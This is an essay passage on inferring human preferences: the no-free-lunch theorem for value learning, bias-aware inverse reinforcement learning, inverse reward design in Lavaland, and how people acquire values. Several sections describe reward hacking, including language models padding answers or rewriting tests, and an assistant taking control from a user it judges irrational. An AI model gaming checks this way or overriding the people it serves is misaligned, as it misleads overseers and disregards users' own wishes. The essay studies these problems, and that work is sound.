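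Under the theorem, asking him what he wants doesn't settle the question either, because speaking is also behaviour. A perversely irrational man who hated doughnuts would say that he loved them. Anyone who believes his answer is assuming that people usually mean what they say. That's a good assumption, but his behaviour alone can't establish it.

If the observer then acts for him, the possible loss is large. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about an agent that has no idea which reward function is correct. Whatever the agent does, its choice is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function.

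### Why simplicity doesn't pick the right explanation

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations, doesn't rule out the perversely irrational man. Most people would immediately reject him as far-fetched, and scientists often use the principle to rule out far-fetched explanations.

They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all the man's behaviour has a million characters. Any explanation that fits must be at least about that long, because adding a short instruction to run its planner on its reward function turns it into a program that reproduces his behaviour. Each explanation in the table needs only the million characters and a few extra lines. For the habitual man, those lines make the planner ignore the reward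 function. For the fond man, they assign a reward of 1 to whatever he does and 0 to everything else, and make the planner choose the action with the highest reward. So all three are about as simple as an explanation can be.

The true explanation, whatever it is, also has an opposite. If the man likes doughnuts, likes being healthy more, and gives in to temptation on about half his walks, the opposite explanation reverses all his wants and has his planner reverse them back before using them. This explanation is only slightly longer and predicts the same behaviour, but it attributes to him the opposite of everything he wants.

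These proofs assume a reasonable programming language, in which short programs can perform simple operations such as reversing a sign. Someone could invent a language in which the single character "0" stood for the true explanation, but they would need to know that explanation first.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any explanation people would accept is much longer than the ones in the table. Their main reason is that such an explanation would have to specify exactly how strong each bias is. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked about the kind of choice that had caught Savage out, people gave different answers about what was rational, and some changed their answers after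 hearing an argument. If the conjecture is wrong, favoring simpler explanations might rule out the ones in the table, but it still couldn't distinguish the true explanation from its opposite.

Looking inside the person might provide more evidence. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker with Bob, and she bets when she has a very strong hand but he is behaving as if his is stronger. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to charm him by losing and have concluded from his behaviour that she will lose. An observer who could read the procedure in her head might see whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour. But the observer would have to know what each part of the procedure stood for, and Steiner doubts that even a complete description of a brain would leave only one possible interpretation.

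### Allowing for temptation and false beliefs

An observer therefore has to assume something about how people plan, but can assume something more realistic than perfect rationality with random slips. Evans and colleagues built a program that allows for temptation and false beliefs.

They represent temptation by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward *d* steps away is worth 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value. The larger *k* is, the more a person favours what is close. Return to the woman going out for lunch, but suppose now that a doughnut shop lies three steps along her route and the vegetarian café five. Each place gives her something on arrival and something else one step later. With *k* = 1 and invented values, she sees them like this:

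| | On arrival | One step later | Worth, seen from her office | Worth, seen from the doughnut shop's door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doughnut shop | 10 | −8 | 0.9 | 6.0 |
| Vegetarian café | 4 | 4 | 1.2 | 2.3 |

The café is better overall, by 8 to 2, and she sets out planning to go there. But at the shop's door she could have the doughnut right away and the regret would come later, so she goes in. Evans and colleagues call someone like her naive, because she doesn't foresee this. A sophisticated person with the same wants foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

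The program calculates how probable many combinations of wants, beliefs, degrees of temptation and randomness are, given the route a person took. Sometimes several remain plausible. For example, someone who takes the long way to the café may be avoiding doughnuts. But if a noodle shop on that route is closed, she may have been heading there, unaware that it was closed.

In one test, a person visited the doughnut shop on two trips and took the long route to the café on a third. The program gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café. A version that did not account for temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the third trip as a random error.

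Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same behaviour. Of 50 people who saw the three trips, 54% thought she preferred the café. The researchers present this as agreement with the program, but the margin of error is 7 points, so the result is also consistent with an even split. Their other experiments are more informative. In one group, 120 people who had already seen her choose the café twice gave the highest ratings to explanations involving temptation. People who hadn't seen those choices more often wrote that she had a false belief or simply liked the place where she ended up, and the program also ranked those explanations above temptation.

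Checking whether a program agrees with people about what someone wants is a sensible first test, but agreement can't show that either the people or the program is right. Evans and colleagues say that finding another standard is a priority.

### What happens when the assumed bias is wrong

The same evidence can make two observers confident of opposite conclusions. Suppose a woman passes the doughnut shop ten times on her way to the café and stops for a doughnut eight times (the numbers are invented). Both observers start out thinking she is equally likely to prefer either place, but they make different assumptions about temptation.

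| | Chance of stopping if she prefers doughnuts | Chance of stopping if she prefers the café | Conclusion after ten trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer who assumes random slips | 0.80 | 0.20 | more than 99.9% sure that she prefers doughnuts |
| Observer who assumes strong temptation | 0.98 | 0.80 | about 95% sure that she prefers the café |

The observer who assumes temptation gives the most weight to the two days she kept walking, since someone who preferred doughnuts would hardly ever do that. If she keeps this pattern up for a hundred trips, both observers become even more certain. The extra data makes things worse for whichever observer started with the wrong assumption, because that observer sees less and less reason to ask her.

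The harm depends on which mistake the assistant makes. If it overlooks temptation, it keeps ordering doughnuts for someone who is trying to give them up. An assistant that wrongly infers temptation hides them from someone who likes them and treats her protests as further evidence of temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system acting purely for someone's benefit would have reason to take control away from her whenever it judged her irrational. It might also change what she wants to something easier to satisfy, if it thought there was even a small chance that her new wants would count as genuine.

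An observer can reduce the danger by considering several possible biases, as Evans and colleagues do, and looking for behaviour that distinguishes between them. A long detour around the shop is hard to explain as a random slip, and so is opening a savings account that you can't withdraw from. People who restrict themselves in these ways provide unusually good evidence of what they are trying to do, but the low take-up of the smokers' contract suggests that most people who struggle with temptation never provide such evidence.

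More recent methods, such as the one in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, still need such assumptions, because all inverse reinforcement learning has to connect behaviour to wants somehow. Even a system with an exact model of how tempting the woman finds doughnuts could mistake a means for an end, and infer that she takes the long route because she enjoys the walk.

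### Whether shared assumptions explain human success

The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, yet people constantly judge what others want and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs, not drawn from observation alone, about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They call these beliefs normative assumptions. The toddler with the broccoli relies on one when she assumes that someone who makes a disgusted face dislikes the food. The same face would also fit a perversely irrational experimenter who was delighted with the food.

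If infants do make special assumptions about people, they might find other kinds of agent harder to understand. Experiments with humanoid robots partly fit this. The review *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development in infants* describes a study in which 17-month-olds followed a person's gaze more often than a robot's. Twelve-month-olds reacted to where a robot was looking but didn't expect an object to appear there, though they do when a person is looking. Yet toddlers seemed to understand robots better if the robots spoke or had socialised with adults beforehand, and infants of six and a half months could identify some of a robot's goals. So infants can extend whatever assumptions they start with to unfamiliar agents fairly quickly.

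Shared assumptions explain why people agree, but they don't show that those people are right. If everyone in a town believed that fidgeting was a sign of guilt, they would agree about who was guilty. The assumptions also vary between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

The research on surrogates is a better test because it compares their judgements with the patients' own answers. It suggests that shared assumptions are good for working out what people generally want, but much less good for finding out how one person differs. Nearly everyone wants a drug that might limit the damage from a stroke, and surrogates almost always knew this. Patients differed more over whether to join a trial, and surrogates did little better than chance at predicting their choices. If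 people assume that others are much like themselves, one would expect these results, and one would also expect surrogates' own wishes to influence their judgements.

Even this only tests predictions of what patients say. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer could score perfectly and still not know what the patients wanted. Researchers who treat the patient's answer as the truth also rely on a shared assumption, that what people calmly say about a hypothetical coma reflects what they want. That is reasonable for most people but less so for someone like Thomas, whose view of his operation depended on which description he had heard last.

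The theorem therefore supports the critics' argument less than it might seem to. It rules out learning what people want from behaviour alone, without assumptions, but people don't learn that way and developers don't have to build machines that do. Developers can build in assumptions, as Evans and colleagues did with temptation. They can also have a system treat written goals as evidence of what the writer meant, or train it on material in which people have already applied their own assumptions many times.

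### Whether a model can learn the assumptions from text

Novels, advice columns and court reports are full of explanations of why people do things. One of Evans and colleagues' participants explained a detour into the doughnut shop by writing that "The temptation was too much to fight". A language model trained to continue such text has to reproduce these explanations, so it should learn much of what people assume about temptation, ignorance, habit and pretence. It is also very unlikely to generate the explanation that someone bought a doughnut because he hates doughnuts and always does what he likes least.

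This doesn't contradict the theorem. Text is behaviour too, and a learner that treated it purely as behaviour would be no closer to knowing what anyone wants. It could predict that people will say "she gave in to temptation" without taking this to be true of her. The extra step is to assume that people's explanations of one another are roughly correct, which no amount of text can justify. But this is a much smaller assumption than a complete theory of human bias, and it covers far more situations than a program about doughnuts and cafés.

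A model that takes this step inherits people's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann note that psychologists discovered many biases only recently and that people tend to overlook their own, so for most of history nobody could have described those biases accurately. Language models also seem to share people's sensitivity to wording. Earp and colleagues discuss the objection that the politeness or vocabulary of a question can change a model's answer. If a model's prediction of what a patient wants depends on how politely the doctor asks, the model has learned a human flaw.

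An accurate picture of people in general may also fail to predict one person's choices. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, asking a model the same question repeatedly did not produce the variety of answers that different people give, and showing it someone's decisions did not reliably make it answer as she would. Surrogates have the same weakness, perhaps because both start with strong assumptions about what people are like and adjust them too little. The small neural network, which started with no such assumptions, did better with the same 20 decisions. But it would be useless for anything other than decisions about kidneys, whereas a model trained on text has at least some basis for predicting choices in cases that its examples don't cover.

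The harder problem is that human text supports both of Steiner's readings of the smoker, in which her craving is either a malfunction or one of her own desires. A language model can learn to explain Thursday's cigarette fluently either way, but how often each explanation appears in the training data doesn't show which one she would accept.

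## Inverse reward design: reading a stated goal as evidence

Someone who writes down a goal for an agent is trying to communicate, unlike someone buying a doughnut, but what she writes may still be a poor statement of what she wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a method for inferring the intended goal from the written one. The agent should treat the written goal as evidence of what its author wanted and interpret it in light of the situation she wrote it for.

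### A goal written for grass and dirt

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer called Alice, who is building a robot that has to drive to a target. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt paths, so she writes a reward function that favours getting there quickly and staying off the grass. The robot does well in her tests. Then it encounters lava, which her reward function doesn't penalise, and drives straight into it.

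*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) gives a more ordinary case. Engineers who design a self-driving car's reward function in clear weather may forget to make the car slow down on wet roads.

Alice's reward function is a proxy, but most robots would treat it as the definition of what she wants. Her tests contained no lava, so the robot would have behaved the same way in them even if she had added a penalty for lava. Her choice of reward function is therefore good evidence of how she feels about grass but no evidence of how she feels about lava.

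People interpret speech in a similar way. If someone says some of the apples are red, listeners usually conclude that the others aren't, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply this reasoning to reward functions, asking what else the designer could have written and what difference it would have made.

### Working back to the intended goal

The method starts with the proxy, a description of the training setting, and a set of possible true rewards, each with a starting probability. It also needs a list of other proxies the designer could have written and a model of how the robot would have behaved under each. Every reward is a weighted sum of a route's feature counts, such as the number of grass cells it crosses.

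Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is likely to choose a proxy to the extent that it leads to truly good behaviour in the training setting. In symbols,

P(proxy | true reward) = e^(*β* × *V*) / *Z*,

where *V* is the true value of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training, and *β* is how good the designer is at choosing proxies. If *β* is 0, she picks one at random. *Z*, the normalising term, is the sum of e^(*β* × *V*) over all the proxies she could have written, and it makes their probabilities add up to one. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

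P(true reward | proxy) ∝ P(true reward) × e^(*β* × *V*) / *Z*.

Suppose Alice tests the robot on a lawn with a dirt path around it. She can write "avoid grass", which makes the robot take the path, or "hurry", which makes it cut across the lawn. The robot considers three things she might want, all equally likely at first, and *β* is 1. (The values are invented.)

| What Alice may want | Value of taking the path | Value of crossing the lawn | Chance that she writes "avoid grass" | Probability after she writes it |
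|---|---|---|---|---|
| An undamaged lawn | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| A fast robot | 1 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| A robot that arrives, by any route | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Without the normalising term, the robot would be 94% sure that Alice didn't care about the route, simply because that row contains the largest numbers. Dividing by *Z* corrects this, since someone equally happy with both routes has no particular reason to write "avoid grass".

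With only two proxies, *Z* is easy to calculate. In a realistic problem there may be infinitely many, and the robot has to solve a planning problem for each one to find out how it would behave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One estimates *Z* from a random sample of proxies. The other replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over all the routes the robot could take. This amounts to running inverse reinforcement learning as if Alice had demonstrated the resulting route *β* times instead of writing a goal, with a larger *β* the more the robot trusts her as a designer.

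### Crossing the lava or going around

Now suppose the robot also considers three possible values for each cell of lava, all equally likely at the start: −1, 0 and +1. The test lawn had no lava, so the numbers in the table are the same whichever value is correct, and the three values remain equally likely.

The robot then reaches a place where it can either cross two cells of lava or take a detour that costs 0.6.

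| Value of each lava cell | Crossing | Detour | Detour, if crossing counts as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | −0.6 | +1.4 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| +1 | +2 | −0.6 | −2.6 |
| Average | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Worst case | −2 | −0.6 | −2.6 |

A robot that plans by the average drives into the lava, because 0 is better than −0.6. It has correctly worked out that it knows nothing about lava, but that doesn't change its plan. A robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour, because −0.6 is better than −2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combined their inference with cautious planning.

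The last column of the table shows a problem with planning for the worst case. If the robot measures everything relative to crossing, then crossing is worth exactly 0 whatever lava is like, while the detour could turn out to be 2.6 worse. The cautious robot now drives into the lava, even though the only change is which option counts as zero. That change has no effect on a robot that plans by the average.

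So someone has to choose a reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the robot's starting position, the average features of its routes in training, and a measure of how much reward was available overall. The training average worked best, which they thought was because the test maps were so similar to the training maps. They expected the right choice to depend on the situation.

In practice, the paper's robot also considers only a random sample of possible rewards, so it can miss the worst one. Suppose there is ice as well as lava, with the same three possible values, and the robot draws ten samples. There is only a 69% chance that at least one sample rates both at −1, but a 97% chance that −1 turns up at least once for each. This probably explains why the robot did better when it took the worst case separately at each step than when it took one worst case for the whole route.

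### The experiments in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated grid maps they called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass, and the researchers counted how often the robot touched lava.

In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, including lava, but nothing in its training showed how much weight to put on the lava indicator. Another version tested reward hacking with two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, one sensor registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. A robot that took its proxy literally could head for the lava, whereas the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors detected.

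In the harder versions, the robot had no indicator for lava and saw each cell as a list of 50 numbers. The researchers gave it a proxy based on 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target cells. The inference still helped when the proxy worked directly on the 50 numbers. When a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, the task was much harder for every method, because the classifier could label a lava cell as the target before the robot began to plan.

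These results show that the calculation can work, but not that it describes real designers. No person wrote any of the proxies, and in the simpler versions the researchers picked them at random. They also chose their planning method by trying several on two of the tasks they later reported, so the results may somewhat overstate performance.

### Asking the designer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their cautious robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones. For example, it would drive around a giant pot of gold. They expected the robot to use the inference mainly to decide when to ask a question.

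The lava example shows how much the robot can gain by asking a question. If Alice tells it the true value of lava, it takes the detour when the value is −1 and crosses otherwise, for a reward of −0.6, 0 or +2. The average is 0.47, compared with 0 for always crossing and −0.6 for always taking the detour. Asking is therefore better than either as long as it reduces the reward by less than 0.47.

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, built a system that chooses which questions to ask the designer. In their example, Alice is designing an assistant that books flights. She adjusts its reward function until it picks the right one, a $7 nonstop flight, but forgets to penalise overnight flights because the assistant never wrongly picked one. The original method can't correct this, because it learns from her reward function only that the $7 flight was best. The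 newer system has her choose between two reward functions, one that would book a $6 overnight flight and one that would book an $8 daytime flight. She would never book either, but her answer is evidence of how much she dislikes flying at night. If the flights are otherwise alike and she chooses the $8 one, avoiding a night flight is worth at least $2 to her.

When each question offered only a few reward functions, the system needed as few as five answers to do better than the original method in new situations. But the answers came from a program that used the same model of the designer that the system used to interpret them, so we can't tell from this test whether real people answer differently. The questions also concern behaviour in the training setting, so if the training list contains no overnight flights, no answer will show how Alice feels about them.

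Ratner and colleagues did use real people, to make goals easier to write. Designers often adjust a reward function to suit one map and find that it now fails on another. Ratner and colleagues had people write a separate reward function for each map, then treated each function as evidence of a single true reward. In one study, 30 people recruited online did this for five maps. Averaged over that study and another with a robot arm, people took 51.4% less time than when they wrote a single function for all situations. The robot's regret, which is how far it fell short of the best possible result, was 69.8% lower in new situations.

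However, the participants weren't expressing their own wishes. The researchers needed a right answer to compare with, so they showed participants the route that a known reward function produced and asked them to reproduce it. The method also had little advantage when every map contained all the relevant features. Ratner and colleagues' robot planned by the average, so it would have crossed the lava.

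### Recent work on reward hacking

Reward hacking is now mostly a problem for large language models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reviews how developers train them. The proxy is usually a score from another model that predicts which answers people will prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Very different behaviour can get the same score under either method. For example, a valid proof and a made-up one may both get full marks if the checker checks only the final answer. The paper describes exploits ranging from padding answers, because raters like long ones, to rewriting the tests.

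Alice's difficulty remains, because the scores are reliable only for the kinds of answers developers had in mind. But when the proxy comes from many thousands of ratings by different people, it is harder to say what situation it was meant for.

Researchers still cite inverse reward design, for example in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), but several recent methods try to limit the damage from a flawed proxy without inferring what its author meant. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes ways to hedge when a model uses an imperfect score to produce its answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) gives less weight to a reward where both models and people are uncertain about it. This avoids having to reconstruct an intention, but it helps only if someone notices the uncertainty, and Alice wasn't uncertain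 about lava because she never thought of it.

The closest of these methods to cautious planning in Lavaland comes from Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They start with a reference policy, an existing way of behaving, and assume that the proxy has a known correlation *r* with the true reward in the situations that policy encounters. They then look for the policy that does best under the worst reward with that correlation. Compared with the reference policy, the new one improves the true reward by at least

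*r* × *P* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(*χ*² − *P*²).

Here *P* is the improvement in the proxy, both improvements are in standard deviations, and *χ*² measures how much the situations the new policy encounters differ from those the reference policy encounters. If *r* is 0.8 and *P* is 1, the guaranteed minimum true improvement is 0.2 when *χ*² is 2. It falls to −0.4 when *χ*² is 5, so the same gain on the proxy might come with a true loss.

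In experiments, this method had better worst-case results than an earlier one that simply penalised departures from the reference policy. But the guarantee holds only if the true reward has the assumed correlation and the new policy enters only situations that the reference policy could also encounter. In Alice's case, the second condition means the robot would have to stay off lava from the start.

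Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, are more pessimistic about goals that a designer never revises. They prove that, under certain conditions, a very capable agent pursuing such a goal will cause a catastrophe unless the goal contains an enormous amount of information about what the designer wants. In their example of an AI system that maintains the software for an energy grid, describing one safe future in full might take terabytes. Most futures one could describe are also impossible to bring about, so the designer might have to list millions or billions of them to include one the system could achieve.

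This seems to apply to a robot that infers Alice's goal and then plans using the average of several possible reward functions, because that average is itself a fixed reward function. It also seems to apply to a robot that plans for the worst case, because giving each outcome the lowest value that any of the functions assigns it produces a fixed function too. Reinterpreting Alice's words adds something she failed to communicate only if it was already in the robot's starting assumptions.

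But the proof assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about the others, or nothing about those outside the same group. Human preferences don't fit this assumption, since someone who learns that Alice doesn't want the robot to melt can guess that she doesn't want it crushed either. Marklund and colleagues leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work. They suggest either limiting what the agent can do or letting it keep learning about the designer's preferences, including by asking her about outcomes it is unsure of.

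### A target for calls and a rule about coffee

People often interpret goals this way without doing any calculations. Suppose a manager at a bank's call centre tells a new employee to handle twelve calls an hour. When she set the target, nearly all the callers wanted to check a balance or reset a password. One afternoon, a man rings because someone has emptied his account, and helping him will take forty minutes.

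An employee who took the target literally would end the man's call after five minutes. A more sensible one would consider what the target was for. The manager may have wanted short queues, solved problems or low costs. When calls were simple, a target of twelve an hour served all three purposes, so the employee can't tell from the target alone which she had in mind. The purposes now conflict, because staying on the line solves the man's problem but lengthens the queue. The employee can ask the manager. If she isn't there, he can look for something acceptable under every purpose, such as passing the man to the fraud team.

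The employee could also raise his score by hanging up on callers so that they ring back and add to his call count. He doesn't need to ask whether this is acceptable, because it makes queues longer, leaves problems unsolved and costs more. An agent can therefore rule out some kinds of reward hacking without knowing exactly what its principal wants.

People can interpret their own resolutions in the same way. Suppose the smoker also resolves to stop taking coffee breaks with her colleagues, because they all smoke. She then moves to an office where nobody does. If she treats her rule as evidence of what she was trying to achieve, she can join her new colleagues for coffee instead of following the rule literally and drinking alone for no reason.

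This can easily become an excuse. Outside the bar on Thursday, she might tell herself that she resolved to quit for her health, and that one cigarette will hardly affect it. But a resolution is most informative about the situations she had in mind when she made it. On Sunday she asked her friend for help because she knew she would crave cigarettes. The craving, like the grass for Alice's robot, was foreseen, while the new office, like the lava, was not. She may still be unable to make this distinction while craving nicotine, so if-then plans that need no interpretation have an advantage.

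The critics assume that methods for making an agent act on underlying intentions fail on humans. Asking what an instruction was for is one such method, and it often works when people have misunderstood the instruction, which counts against the premise as a general claim. It helps much less with the smoker, who understood her resolution. It also doesn't address the premise that a superintelligence is at least as hard to align as a human.

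### When the inference goes wrong

The robot can infer only goals that are already on its list. If the possible values for lava had been 0 and +1, even the cautious robot would have crossed, because the lowest possible value was 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue. No weighted sum of the three is likely to match what Alice wants, so the true reward probably isn't on the list.

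*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a more basic objection to related methods, which is that being uncertain about which utility function someone has is different from being uncertain about whether she has one. If some of her values can't be weighed against each other, none of the candidate functions is correct. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) assumes the opposite in its model, where a designer could specify her preferences given enough time and is uncertain only because she has to do it quickly. That assumption seems right for Alice, who would penalise lava as soon as someone mentioned it, but wrong for Joe in the cafeteria, who might think about cake and fruit all day without finding a preference between them. Planning for the worst case handles missing preferences better than planning for the average, because it needs only a set of acceptable interpretations, not the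 probability that each is true. But the robot still builds that set by assuming that the designer was pursuing a single goal.

It also has to be right about how the designer behaves. In the lawn example, the probability that Alice wants a fast robot falls from 16% to 0.4% if the robot's model sets *β* to 5 instead of 1. If she does want a fast robot but carelessly clicked the wrong option, the higher setting will make the robot almost rule out what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat designers' mistakes as random, but acknowledge that real designers may make systematic ones.

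Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies here too. In the formula, reversing the signs of *β* and all the true values leaves every probability unchanged. So a competent designer who wants the lawn undamaged and a perversely incompetent one who wants it ruined would be equally likely to write "avoid grass". The method rules out the perverse designer only by assuming *β* is positive.

The robot can also be wrong about what she had in mind. Perhaps she knew about the lava and left it out because the robot is heatproof. The manager may have thought about fraud victims and decided that the employee should pass them on after five minutes. An agent that treats every gap in its instructions as an oversight will second-guess people who left the gap on purpose.

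A cautious system can do less as the world becomes less familiar. The robot in Lavaland could usually find a route over dirt and grass, because only 5% of the cells were lava. If half of them had been lava, it might have had no acceptable route and stayed where it was. A system asked to invent new technologies would constantly be in that position. It could ask for guidance, but it might have more questions than people could answer, including some about things they don't understand well enough to judge.

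An agent can infer an intention perfectly and still not serve it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues didn't face this problem, because they programmed their planner to pursue whatever goals the inference produced. The employee isn't programmed that way, so he may know exactly what his target was for and still hang up on the man because his bonus depends on the number of calls.

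## How people acquire values, and whether AI could

The call-centre employee who hangs up on a robbed caller knows what his manager wants but doesn't care enough about it. Yet most people come to care about things besides their own comfort, starting in childhood. Moral learning is the process of acquiring norms and values and coming to be motivated by them. If upbringing can bring this about, that counts against the claim that no method of alignment works on humans, and AI developers might be able to imitate upbringing.

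### Working out how much other people count

In 2017 the cognitive scientists Max Kleiman-Weiner, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed a model of how children learn to weigh one person's interests against another's. In the model, which builds on inverse planning, the child assumes that adults give everyone's interests some weight and works out those weights from the adults' actions.

Suppose a girl sees her mother give up an hour to save a neighbour three hours. If the mother is acting sensibly, she must value an hour of the neighbour's time at least a third as much as an hour of her own. On another evening, the mother won't spend an hour to save a stranger two, so she must value a stranger's hour less than half as much as her own. Adults get tired and make mistakes, so the girl treats each choice as imperfect evidence.

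She also uses each adult as evidence about the others. After watching several of them put neighbours before strangers, she can guess how another adult will behave, or how they will all treat a neighbour who moved in yesterday. In the model, this is how the child gets from a few examples to judgements about people she has never met.

So far, she could predict everyone's behaviour without caring about anybody. The model adds what Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call meta-values, which are preferences about what her own weights should be. She wants them to resemble those of the people around her and to fit her own feelings. If she believes that refugees hardly matter and then becomes close friends with one, her weights no longer fit her feelings, and the simplest change may be to give all refugees more weight. The model can therefore explain why a society's morals sometimes shift within a few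 generations and sometimes barely move.

But the model takes the meta-values as given. A child without meta-values could learn the same weights and act on none of them. Also, the evidence for the model comes from simulations, which show that a learner could acquire values this way, not that children do.

### When the caregiver leaves

*Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) offers an explanation for why people keep much of what they learned from caregivers, even when the caregivers are no longer there to praise them. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, a behaviour usually disappears once nothing rewards it. A child who shares her toys because her father praises her should therefore stop once he is gone. The paper suggests that she continues because she has learned to predict her father's approval and uses that prediction to reward herself.

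They tested the idea on a simulated agent that moves around a five-by-five grid containing three obstacles and a green square. Each step forward reduces the agent's reward by 0.045, and a simulated caregiver adds 0.4 whenever the agent reaches the square. If the square is four steps away, the trip earns 0.4 − 4 × 0.045 = 0.22. Without the caregiver, the same trip earns −0.18, and the agent would do better to turn on the spot, which carries no penalty. When the caregiver left after 6,000 rounds, an ordinary agent soon stopped reaching the square.

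A second agent stored the approval it received and used it to train a separate network, which predicted how much the caregiver would approve of each action in each situation. The agent's total reward was

*U* = *R*<sub>e</sub> + *P* × *R*<sub>s</sub> + (1 − *P*) × *R*<sub>i</sub>.

Here *R*<sub>e</sub> is the reward or penalty from the environment, *R*<sub>s</sub> is the caregiver's approval, and *R*<sub>i</sub> is the predicted approval. *P* is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 after the caregiver leaves. This agent kept reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

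The agent could also keep learning without the caregiver. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents on grids with one obstacle, removed the caregiver, and moved them to grids with five. Agents that learned from predicted approval did significantly better than copies that had stopped learning, and about as well as agents that still received actual approval. Predicting whether the caregiver would like a single move is easier than planning a whole route, so the predictions may stay accurate in places where the agent's old habits fail. In another experiment, the caregiver gave approval when a different player reached its goal, which required the agent to move a boulder out of that player's way. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner report that their model internalised this helpful behaviour too.

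The method failed when the agent's upbringing was too short. With a predictor trained on only a twelfth of the data, the agent's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but the agent reached the square less often. It had learned to walk in loops that the faulty predictor rated highly. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner call this a form of reward hacking, in which the proxy is something like the agent's own conscience. Similarly, a child whose father had praised her only a few times for tidying might conclude that he liked to see her carrying toys, and feel she was being good when she just moved them from one corner to another.

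In the simulation, each doubling of the approval the agent observed cut the prediction error about tenfold. But the simulated caregiver cared about one thing and could always see whether it had happened. A real father praises the tidying he notices, so a child who predicted his approval perfectly might learn to tidy only the parts of the room he can see from the door.

Developers already reward language models using another model's predictions of what people will prefer. This technique inspired Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulations, which suggest that children may acquire values in a similar way but don't really offer AI developers a new method. The simulations also don't explain how an agent comes to care about what others approve of, because Rong and Kleiman-Weiner wrote predicted approval into their agent's reward.

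### Humans as proof that it can be done

Turner and Pope think that the way people form values is the best available evidence that alignment can work. Some people care deeply about others, so there must be a real process in their brains and lives that produced that care, and it can be studied. A scheme invented at a whiteboard may not correspond to anything that works. Turner and Pope want to understand the human process well enough to use it on purpose, not to copy the average person.

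One of their examples is diamonds. Alignment theorists have long wondered how to make a machine care about real diamonds rather than sensor readings that indicate a diamond. Many people care about real diamonds, even though no gene contains a description of one. Genes seem to supply fairly crude rewards, for things such as sweetness or warmth, and a brain that learns from them becomes attached to particular objects, dogs and people. If that is right, developers may not have to write down everything they want a system to value.

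Critics reply that people vary enormously in how much they care about others. In the debate that followed, a defender of the argument saw this variation as a reason for optimism. Picking the kindest person out of a thousand takes only about ten yes-or-no choices, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If so little selection finds someone so much kinder than average, the defender argued, a deliberate effort might go much further. But picking the tallest person out of a thousand takes the same number of choices, and that doesn't show that a person could grow to ten metres.

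### Evolution, contraception and childhood

Yudkowsky draws the opposite lesson from human evolution. Natural selection relentlessly favoured one thing, passing on genes, yet it produced people who don't pursue that as a goal and who use contraception. So a system trained hard on an exact objective may not pursue that objective, particularly once its circumstances change.

Pope replies that an AI's training should be compared with one person's life, not with evolution. Evolution acted on genes, which shape a person's reward circuitry and way of learning, and a lifetime of experience then shapes what the person values. Training adjusts an AI's network directly, much as experience adjusts a brain. People's values usually have a lot in common with what they found rewarding, so someone who grew up loving dogs probably doesn't want a future without dogs.

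He also argues that selection could not have made early humans value genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it and selection can't favour a trait that nobody has. Researchers also have much more evidence about learning than about evolution, because humans evolved once, whereas billions of people are forming values now and can be studied. Pope's rough estimate put 60% of the weight on human learning, 4% on evolution, and the rest on other sources such as economics and machine learning. He later said he had moved a long way towards relying on results from machine learning.

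His point about concepts is the most persuasive. A language model trains on a great deal of text about honesty before anyone rewards it for being honest, so it doesn't face the obstacle that early humans did. But that text also covers how to seem honest. If raters reward answers that look honest, training may strengthen either honesty or the appearance of it. The billions of human examples are also weaker evidence than they seem, because people share nearly all their genes and are born with similar reward circuitry.

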